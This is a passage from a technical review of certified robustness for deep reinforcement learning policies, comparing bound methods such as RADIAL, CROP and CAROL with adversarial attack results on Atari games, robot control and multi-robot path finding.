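The evaluator first needs bounds on the network's outputs. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, starts with a range for each input, such as the true pixel value plus or minus 1/255, and passes the ranges through the network layer by layer. At a linear layer, each output's half-width is the sum of the incoming half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. For a function that never decreases, such as the common ReLU, it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the range. The last layer then gives a lower bound $\underline q_i$ and an upper bound $\overline q_i$ on the score of each action $i$, valid for every allowed alteration. The reachable set is

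$$\Gamma(s)=\{\,i:\ \overline q_i(s)\ \ge\ \max_j \underline q_j(s)\,\}.$$

An attacker can't force an action outside this set, because some other action always scores higher.

The set may also contain actions that no attacker can force. Suppose a policy takes one number $x$ as input, and an attacker can shift it by up to 0.1 from its true value of 0. Braking scores $1+x$ and accelerating scores $0.9+x$, so the policy always brakes. But bounding each score separately gives 0.9 to 1.1 for braking and 0.8 to 1.0 for accelerating. These ranges overlap, so accelerating counts as reachable. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly would avoid the mistake, but it usually takes more computation.

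If a set includes actions the attacker cannot force, the lower bound on the return is still valid, because extra action sequences can only lower the minimum. But the bound can be far too low, and every extra branch lengthens the search. If the sets were exact and the policy and environment were deterministic, a full search under a per-step budget would find the exact worst-case return from its start state.

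### Following every branch or only one

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues proposed two scores of this kind alongside their RADIAL defence, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. The absolute worst-case reward is the lowest return over all sequences of reachable actions. With two reachable actions at each of 80 steps, there are $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, sequences to try. The greedy worst-case reward is the return from a single sequence, built by choosing at each step the reachable action with the lowest estimated value, or for A3C the lowest probability. The computation therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the episode.

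A two-step tree shows what the greedy search can miss. Suppose the attacker can force either action at each step and the reward comes at the end.

| First action | Estimated value of first action | Second action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | A | 10 |
| Left | 10 | B | 0 |
| Right | 6 | C | 6 |
| Right | 6 | D | 5 |

The estimate of 10 for going left ignores later interference, as the critic attack's estimates do. The greedy search therefore goes right, takes D and reports a return of 5, while the full search finds the return of 0.

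The greedy score can also be too low. Suppose the interval bounds include B and D even though no alteration can cause them. The worst-case return is then 6, but the greedy score is still 5. The score can therefore err in either direction. It is a guarantee only if every step has a single reachable action, because then there are no branches to miss. Estimates that allow for continued attack, like WocaR's, could make missing a branch less likely, but they are learned and can be wrong.

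The absolute score is a valid lower bound only if both the policy and the environment are deterministic. In a random environment, one search covers one set of random events, and the minimum it finds can exceed the worst-case expected return if those events are favourable.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two scores on the Atari game Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road. They checked only whether a RADIAL-DQN policy would score its first point within 80 steps. The scores agreed in every episode at budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, apparently in units of 1/255. At 1.3 and 1.4 they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy score was too high in the other three.

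This is weaker support for the greedy score than it seems. The same paper certifies 99.8% of the RADIAL-DQN policy's actions on Freeway as unchangeable at a budget of 1/255. At that rate, an 80-step episode averages 0.16 steps with more than one reachable action, so in most episodes both searches follow the unattacked game. The test is also weak evidence about full games, in which an early error has much longer to take effect.

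### Greedy scores on Atari games

The table gives results at a budget of 1/255, averaged over 20 runs. The A3C policies have no defence.

| Policy and game | No attack | PGD | Greedy worst case | Share of actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, BankHeist | 1,109 | 1,103 | 0.5 | 0.000 |
| SA-DQN, BankHeist | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,197 | 0.976 |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,345 | 0.981 |
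| SA-DQN, Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
| RADIAL-DQN, Freeway | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.25 | 0.998 |
| A3C, Pong | 21 | 21 | −21 | 0.000 |
| SA-DQN, Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 1.000 |
| RADIAL-DQN, Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0.894 |
| A3C, RoadRunner | 34,420 | 31,040 | 0 | 0.000 |
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 0.602 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 0.994 |

The A3C policies look robust under PGD, but their greedy scores are at or near the lowest possible. PGD may have missed a severe weakness, or the bounds may have been so loose that the greedy search took actions no attacker could force. On BankHeist and RoadRunner, PGD at 3/255 cuts the A3C policies' returns to 535 and 3,025, so those policies are fragile at a slightly larger budget. On Pong, the A3C policy still scored 21 at 3/255, which makes loose bounds a more plausible explanation there, although PGD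 is not a strong attack.

The greedy score also favours policies whose training tightened their bounds. RADIAL trains a network so that the ranges for good and bad actions overlap less, which directly shrinks the reachable sets. An equally robust network with looser bounds would get a lower greedy score.

RADIAL-DQN's score of 45,770 on RoadRunner is above its clean return by less than one standard error, but a true lower bound calculated on the same episodes could not exceed their clean return.

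Oikarinen and colleagues argue that the greedy score predicts performance under attack better than the share of certified actions does. They cite Freeway and Pong, which are poor examples at this budget. SA-DQN scores lower on Freeway only because its clean return is lower, and its greedy score is no lower than that return. In Pong, both policies have a perfect greedy score. Their RADIAL-A3C policies are better examples. In Pong, 75.5% of the RADIAL-A3C policy's actions are certified and its greedy score is a perfect 21. On BankHeist, a similar share is certified (71.8%), but the greedy score is 18% below the clean return.

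### CROP's search for a lower bound

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, turned the full search into a certificate. Their policy averages a DQN's value estimates over 10,000 noisy copies of each observation and takes the action with the highest average. (CROP's bounds on the mean and percentiles apply to a different policy, which acts on one noisy copy.) Averaging limits how quickly the estimates can change with the observation, so a formula gives the reachable actions without interval bounds. Let $q_1\ge q_2\ge\dots$ be the averages, rescaled so that the lowest and highest possible estimates become 0 and 1. An alteration with a length below

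$$r_k=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_{k+1})\big]$$

can cause only one of the $k$ best actions. For example, if $\sigma=0.5$ and three actions have averages of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, then $r_1$ is 0.15 and $r_2$ is 0.34. An attacker with a per-step budget of 0.2 could force the second action but not the third.

These radii depend heavily on the range used for rescaling. In an example by Sun, Gao and Weng, narrowing the range from [−10, 10] to [−3.5, 3.5] raised the radius from 0.007 to 0.086. CROP estimates the range from sampled states and clips the network's outputs to it. A poor estimate therefore doesn't invalidate the certificate, but a range that is too wide enlarges the reachable sets.

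The search starts with a budget of zero, for which the bound is the return of the unattacked episode. It stores every alternative action it encounters in a queue, ordered by the budget needed to force it. It then raises the budget to the first value in the queue, plays that action in the simulator and follows all reachable actions from the new state to the end of the episode. The lowest return found so far is the bound until the budget reaches the next value in the queue. One search produces bounds for a series of budgets.

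If rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a branch once its accumulated reward reaches the lowest return found so far. To use this shortcut, the researchers changed the scoring so that losing a ball carried no penalty. They limited the search to 200 steps on Freeway and Pong, and to ten steps on CartPole and the driving task Highway, where rewards come at almost every step. The search still took from a few hours to five days, because the number of branches can grow exponentially.

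The certificate covers one start state in a deterministic environment. Fixing the random seed makes the Atari games deterministic, but a guarantee on the average return would require a search from every start state. The stated confidence also falls as the search tree grows. Each decision uses a 95% confidence level, so Wu and colleagues give an overall confidence of $0.95^N$, where $N$ is the number of states at which an attack is possible. They expect $N$ to be small in practice, but at $N = 20$ the confidence is only 36%. Raising each level to 99.95% would give about 95% confidence over 100 states, and would widen the allowance for sampling error only from 1.2% to 2.0% of the range of value estimates.

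On Freeway, RADIAL had the highest certified returns of the six training methods, followed by the two versions of SA-DQN. Returns over 200 steps are only a few points:

| Policy, Freeway | Budget per step | Certified return at one noise level | Certified return at a higher noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN (convex bounds) | 0.001 | 3 ($\sigma=0.005$) | 1 (large $\sigma$) |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1.2 | 2 ($\sigma=0.75$) | 1 ($\sigma=1.0$) |
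| RADIAL-DQN | 1.5 | 1 ($\sigma=1.5$) | 0 ($\sigma=4.0$) |

The budget limits the combined length of the alteration at each step. Changing every value of a raw 210-by-160 colour frame by one brightness level would require a budget of about 1.25. More noise usually raised the bound at large budgets, but too much noise lowered it, as the table shows.

In Pong, the search certified a return above zero only when both the noise and the budget were small, and SA-DQN did better than RADIAL. The 200-step horizon leaves little return to certify. In an episode that Wu and colleagues illustrate, the policy scored about once every 80 steps, so the horizon covers only one or two points of a game played to 21.

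### CAROL's bounds for simulated robots

A search over branches needs a finite list of actions, but Hopper's policy sets three torques on a continuous scale, and even a tiny alteration can change them slightly. Sun, Gao and Weng therefore bound the region that must contain the action. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, carry such regions through a whole sequence of steps. Their method, CAROL, uses abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that calculates with sets of values so that each result contains every possible outcome.

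CAROL represents the robot's state as a box, with a range for each variable. At each step it widens the box by the attack budget to cover every possible observation, and passes the widened box through the policy to get a box of actions. A learned model of the environment then turns the states and actions into a range of rewards and a new box of states, which CAROL widens by the model's measured error. Adding up the lowest reward from each step gives a lower bound on the return for one start state and one draw of the random noise. CAROL averages these bounds over many draws.

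Yang and colleagues give a two-step example. The state starts at 1, the policy's action equals the observed state, and both the reward and the next state equal the state plus the action. The next state also includes zero-mean noise, which doesn't change the expected return. Without an attack, the expected return is 6. If the attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5, the boxes give an expected return between 4 and 8. The lower bound is exact, because an attacker who lowers both observations by 0.5 reduces the expected return to 4.

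The boxes are much looser for a policy that corrects errors. Suppose the action is minus the observed state in the same environment without noise. The next state is then minus the attacker's last shift, so it is always within 0.5 of zero. A box calculation treats the state and the action as if they could vary independently, so it doesn't account for the correction. The box's half-width is 0.5 after one step, then 1.5, 3.5 and 7.5, and it exceeds 500 after ten steps. Practical verifiers track some of the dependencies between state and action, but this kind of error still accumulates.

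The guarantee also depends on the learned model. Let $W$ be the bound for one draw, $\hat W$ its average over $N$ draws, and $\delta_E$ the probability that the model's error at a step exceeds the measured allowance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the return under the strongest attack over $T$ steps is at least

$$\hat W-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{\delta N}}-\big[1-(1-\delta_E)^T\big]K.$$

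The constant $K$ depends on the largest possible model error and on how strongly the policy and the model react to changes, and it can grow exponentially with $T$. With the 25 start states used in the experiments, the sampling term at 95% confidence is about 0.9 standard deviations of $W$. With the experiments' $\delta_E=0.1$, the final term is 65% of $K$ for 10 steps and 88% for 20. The published charts show $\hat W$ per step without subtracting these two terms, so the plotted values are not certified returns.

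The theorem also assumes that the error rate holds for every state and action. But the researchers measured this rate on held-out data from ordinary episodes, and an attack may push the robot into states that such data rarely cover.

To compare training methods fairly, Yang and colleagues trained five more environment models and used each one to calculate bounds for every policy. CAROL policies had consistently higher bounds than policies trained with SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO or MBPO, the undefended algorithm that CAROL builds on. These main tests used a budget of 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller than the training budgets. Even with this small budget, CAROL no longer gave a good bound at ten steps for Ant or at 20 steps for HalfCheetah, and a full episode lasts 1,000 steps.

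Full-episode results exist only for an actual attack, MAD, at the budgets used in training. Each cell gives the clean return and then the return under MAD, averaged over 100 episodes.

| Robot | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
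| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

Under the MAD attack, CAROL clearly leads only on HalfCheetah. Its lead over SA-PPO on Ant is about one standard error, and SA-PPO does better on Walker2d. Training for higher bounds therefore did not reduce performance much, but MAD is too weak an attack for these figures to indicate the worst case.

### Guarantees against random noise

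Some sensors produce random errors that no attacker chooses. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, bound the expected return when the noise follows a known distribution. For the lower bound, they look for a function $h$ of the state that satisfies

$$h(s)\le r(s)+\mathbb E[h(s')]$$

in every state where the episode continues, where $r(s)$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. The reward collected so far plus $h$ then never falls on average. If $h$ is at most $M$ when the episode ends, the expected return from $s_0$ is at least $h(s_0)-M$. Reversing the inequality gives an upper bound. A related result limits the probability that the return falls below a chosen level, which a bound on the mean cannot do.

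The researchers train a neural network to serve as $h$, then check the condition on a grid of states, with a margin that covers the gaps between grid points. If the check fails, they add the failing states to the training data and try again. In tests on CartPole and a control problem with two variables, the bounds closely enclosed the average returns of 200 simulated episodes from each start state.

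The method needs the exact equations of motion, and the grid limits it to small problems. With 50 points per variable, CartPole's four variables need 6.25 million grid points, and Hopper's 11 would need about $5\times10^{18}$. Its lower bound is not a certified return, because an attacker can choose alterations that are each possible under the noise distribution but very unlikely to occur in a damaging sequence.

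### Later work on reachable states

Recent certified returns, such as those by Wang and colleagues and by Li, Panda and Xiang, rely on smoothing. Researchers still work on reachable sets, but mainly to prove that a controller stays safe. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a solver takes a policy and a safety property and produces a counterexample, a proof or a list of unsafe regions.

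The closest successor to CAROL is *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026). It computes a set containing every state a controlled robot can reach from an uncertain starting point, using either known equations of motion or a learned model, and also uses these sets in training. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) studies controllers that act on uncertain states, a setting close to that of an observation attack.

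*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) deals with controllers that fail such a check. It points out that a state can be safe even though no available action keeps the next state safe, so its method, ReachECO, derives corrections from the states the system can reach over several steps. The greedy search has a similar problem when a branch looks good until the following step.

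A safety proof can sometimes also certify a return. CartPole gives one point for each step the pole stays up, so a proof that no allowed alteration can make the pole fall within 200 steps certifies a return of 200. On Hopper, a proof that the robot stays upright would certify the bonus for each step but not the reward for speed.

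## Attack results and guarantees for the same policy

If an attack and a certificate concern the same policy, budget and measure of return, the worst-case return lies between the certified return and the return under the attack. For example, the smoothed policy with $\sigma=0.4$ from the earlier tables averages 189 without an attack and has a certified return of 86 at a total budget of 0.8. If the strongest attack tried within that budget leaves a return of 170, the worst case is between 86 and 170. An operator who needs an average of 80 can then accept the policy, one who needs 180 can reject it, and one who needs 150 can't decide from these two numbers.

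Both ends of the range have sampling error. If the certificate holds at 95% confidence and the evaluator adds a 95% margin to the attacked return, the range holds with at least 90% confidence.

### Attacks on smoothed policies

Kumar and colleagues designed an attack that works within the total budget their certificates use. Against DQN policies, it takes gradient steps towards an observation that makes the policy choose an action with a low estimated value. To save budget, it interferes only if the loss in estimated value exceeds a threshold. For most tasks, they tried three or four thresholds, with 1,000 episodes for each. At each budget, they plotted the lowest average return from this small suite of attacks.

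Against smoothed policies, the attack averaged its value estimates and gradients over 128 draws of noise. The policies still earned far more than their certificates guaranteed, and the researchers could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. The policy acts on a single noisy observation, so an attacker's alteration that makes a bad action look best on average may fail for the noise the policy actually draws.

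Even when the gap between attacked and certified returns is wide, some comparisons between policies are certain. On CartPole and one-round Pong at large budgets, the smoothed policies' certified returns exceeded the undefended policies' attacked returns, so the undefended policies had the lower worst-case return.

Wang and colleagues attacked their CAMP policies and the policies trained only with noise, using 1,000 episodes per test. At each step, the attack searches for alterations that force each alternative action and keeps the one that leads to the lowest estimated value. Any unused budget carries over to the next step. They ran the attack with PGD and with APGD, which shortens its gradient steps as it runs, so it can change an action with a smaller alteration. The total budgets were 0.2 to 1.0 on CartPole, 0.4 to 2.0 on Highway, and 0.05 to 0.35 on the Atari games. On Highway, the policies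 trained only with noise lost much of their return at every budget tested, while CAMP policies trained with noise were unaffected.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the attacked returns were higher than the certified returns. The first is that a certificate is a lower bound on the worst case, which explains the direction of the gap but not its size. The second is that the attacks use their budget from the first step onwards instead of saving it for the steps where an error would reduce the return most. If so, a better-timed attack would produce a lower return and narrow the gap.

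A third possible reason is that the published pseudocode for the attack passes the altered observation to the policy without adding noise. If the experiments followed it, the attacks tested the unsmoothed policy, while the certificates apply to the smoothed one. The two numbers would then not give a range for the worst-case return of either policy.

### Where attacks and certificates agree

Wu and colleagues ran PGD attacks to check how tight CROP's bounds are. Each attack used ten gradient steps and could alter every observation up to the certified per-step budget. For the bound from searching over actions, they ran the attack once from the same start state as the search. The return under attack equalled the certified return over a wide range of budgets. Where the two are equal, they give the exact worst-case return for that start state and the 200 steps of the search, subject to the certificate's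 confidence level.

Agreement between the lowest return under attack and the certified return is sometimes easy to achieve. At very small budgets, no action can change, so the certified return equals the return without an attack, and any attack matches it. At large budgets, if scores can't be negative, an attack that reduces the score to zero establishes the worst case without a certificate. Agreement is most informative about the bound at budgets in between, where some actions can change but the policy still scores. Even there, an exact match is more likely when scores are only a few points.

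No return under attack fell below its certified lower bound, and Wu and colleagues describe this as validating the bounds. This is weak support, because an incorrect bound would also pass the test if the attack were too weak to expose the error.

They also found that some training methods had equal returns under attack but very different certified returns. Suppose two policies both have a return of 3 under attack, with certified returns of 2 and 0. The first has the better guarantee, but the second may have the higher worst-case return if its certified return is a loose bound.

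An average attacked return can be lower than CROP's bound on the median return without contradicting it, because a mean can be lower than a median. For example, if a policy scores 2 in 60% of attacked episodes and 0 in the rest, its mean return is 1.2, but its median is 2, which is consistent with a certified median of 2.

Wu and colleagues also say that their mean and percentile bounds do not apply to an adaptive attacker. PGD is adaptive in this sense because it responds to states that depend on earlier noise. But Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers such attackers and implies both bounds, so the comparison is still valid.

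### Converting between budgets

If an attacker can change each of $d$ inputs by up to $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, the total change can have an $\ell_2$ norm of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{dT}$, which is usually far more than smoothing certificates cover.

| Attack | Limit per input | Inputs altered per step | Steps | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 17 | 1,000 | 19.6 |
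| Hopper | 0.075 | 11 | 1,000 | 7.9 |
| Atari, newest frame only | 1/255 | 7,056 | 250 | 5.2 |

The CartPole certificates cover total perturbations of up to about 1. Even if a certificate existed for HalfCheetah at that budget, it would guarantee almost nothing about the return under the usual attacks, which can use nearly 20 times as much. Adding more noise would not solve this, because keeping $B/\sigma$ at 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 19.6. If the inputs are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the policy would get almost no usable information from them with that much noise.

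The conversion also works in reverse. CartPole has four inputs and up to 200 steps, so a certificate for a total budget of 1 covers every attack that changes each input by at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035, at each step. A certificate for a per-step length of $\varepsilon$ covers every attack with a total budget of $\varepsilon$ or less, since such an attack can't exceed $\varepsilon$ at any step.

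The combined length of an attack's alterations may be much less than the largest possible total. If Hopper falls after 100 steps, for example, the combined length is at most 2.5. But an attacked return is comparable with a certificate for 2.5 only if the attack stays within that limit in every episode. The simplest way to ensure this is to stop the attack when it reaches the limit.

When a policy reads several frames at once, Kumar and colleagues let the attacker alter each frame only when it first appears, and the alteration stays in the policy's memory. One alteration can thus affect several decisions but counts toward the attack budget only once. An attack that altered all four frames of an Atari observation afresh at each step would double the total in the table, to 10.4.

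### When the certified policy is not the one in use

A smoothing certificate applies only if the policy runs with the same kind of noise used to certify it. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) studies four robots that share one policy and must reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid, each seeing only the cells around it. Even without an attack, adding the noise reduces the share of robots that reach their goals within 64 steps to about 65%. Ahmed therefore deploys the policy without the noise and uses the certificate only to check how smooth the policy is.

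This certificate covers actions, not returns. It gives the certified radius, which is the size of alteration that provably can't change the smoothed policy's action, averaged over 1,500 observations. The table compares it with the deployed policy's success under 21 attack settings, including FGSM, PGD and several kinds of sensor noise. Adv-PPO trains on attacked observations, and MACER is an extra training objective that increases the certified radius.

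| Training method | Success without attack | Lowest success over 21 settings | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER during training | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Adv-PPO, then MACER in a separate stage | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The last policy has the largest certified radius but the lowest success under attack. Both can be true because the certificate guarantees only that the smoothed policy keeps the same action within that radius, even if the action is bad. With the 500 noise samples and 99.9% confidence that Ahmed used, the radius can't exceed about 0.22 for any policy. The last policy's average of 0.207 is close to that limit, so noise almost never changed its actions, although those actions often failed to bring the robots to their goals.

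The budgets also differ greatly. Each robot's observation has 75 inputs, so an attack that changes each input by 0.20 has a Euclidean length of 1.73 per step, about eight times the largest average radius in the table.

The smoothed version succeeded 65% of the time without an attack, so its certified success rate could not be higher than that. The best unsmoothed policy succeeded 77.5% of the time under the worst setting tested. An operator therefore has to choose between a possible guarantee of at most 65% and better test results with no guarantee.

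### Tasks with the same name

Attack results and certificates for the same game often come from different versions of it. In full games of Freeway, good policies score more than 30 points. Wang and colleagues stop each game after 250 steps, and their policies trained without noise score 4. A certified return of 3, which would be poor in a full game, would therefore be excellent in their shorter version.

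The game's rules can also differ. Kumar and colleagues used a version of the Atari games that sometimes repeats the policy's previous action at random. Without this randomness, a policy could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations. CROP's search, by contrast, needs a deterministic game.

Training with the same method on the same game can produce different policies. Wang and colleagues trained policies with Kumar and colleagues' method and obtained different certificates and attacked returns. They suggest that a different software library and a different scaling of pixel values caused the differences. An attacked return from one paper and a certificate from another therefore don't give a range for either policy's worst-case return.

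### Narrowing the range

Better timing could strengthen attacks with a total budget. The budget limits the sum of the alterations' squared lengths, so halving the length needed to change an action allows four times as many changes. With a total of 1, an attacker can make 16 alterations of length 0.25 or 64 of length 0.125. But if it makes them all at the start of a CartPole episode, the policy may recover and balance the pole for the remaining steps. The attacks in these smoothing studies are all gradient attacks that plan one step at a time. A trained attacker could learn when to interfere, provided that it can observe its remaining budget.

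Repeating the same kind of attack may reduce success much less than changing the kind of attack. Ahmed reran PGD from five random starting points and kept the lowest result, which reduced success by a further three to eight percentage points. At a limit of 0.20, the undefended policy still had 72.5% success, but Ahmed reports that the single-step FGSM attack cut it to 2.5%.

Running more test episodes can raise a certificate without changing the policy. For a CartPole policy that scores 200 in every test episode, increasing the number of episodes from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise the Clopper–Pearson certificate at $B=2\sigma$ from about 175 to about 192. The gain is smaller for policies that sometimes fail. At 0.2 seconds per episode, 100,000 episodes would take less than six hours.

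An evaluator can check how much of the gap between the attack result and the certificate comes from sampling by recalculating the certificate from the observed frequencies, without allowing for sampling error. The recalculated value is not a guarantee, but if it is much higher than the certificate, more episodes are worth running. If it is still low, raising the certificate requires a policy that is less sensitive to noise or a method that uses more information about the environment. In full Pong, for example, a bound could use the fact that an attack on one round has little effect on later rounds.

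Attacks can also reduce the computation needed for certificates. Wu and colleagues suggest starting CROP's search with a low return from an actual attack, so that it can abandon more branches early. For Pong, they also suggest skipping the steps when the ball is travelling between the paddles.

### Reading a wide gap or a reversed one

A policy with a high minimum return over attacks and a low certified return may be robust or fragile. The low certified return is not evidence of fragility, because the bound may be loose or the allowance for sampling error large. A stronger attack could also reduce the return below the minimum found so far. Until someone narrows the gap between the minimum and the certified return, an operator who needs a guarantee can rely only on the certified return.

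If the attacked return is lower than the certified return, one of the numbers is wrong or the two are not comparable. Suppose a policy has a certified return of 175 but averages 160 over 1,000 attacked episodes, with a standard deviation of 40. The standard error is 1.3, so chance variation in the attack test can't explain a difference of 15 points. The certificate may be too high because of an unlucky sample, which a 95% confidence level allows in up to one case in 20. Certifying again with fresh episodes would test this.

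The evaluator should then check that both tests used the same policy, noise, task, episode length and discounting, that no attacked episode exceeded the budget, and that the attacker could not predict the noise. If all these conditions hold, the error is in the certificate's proof or code. Even a simple attack can expose such an error, because any valid attack that brings the return below the bound refutes the bound.
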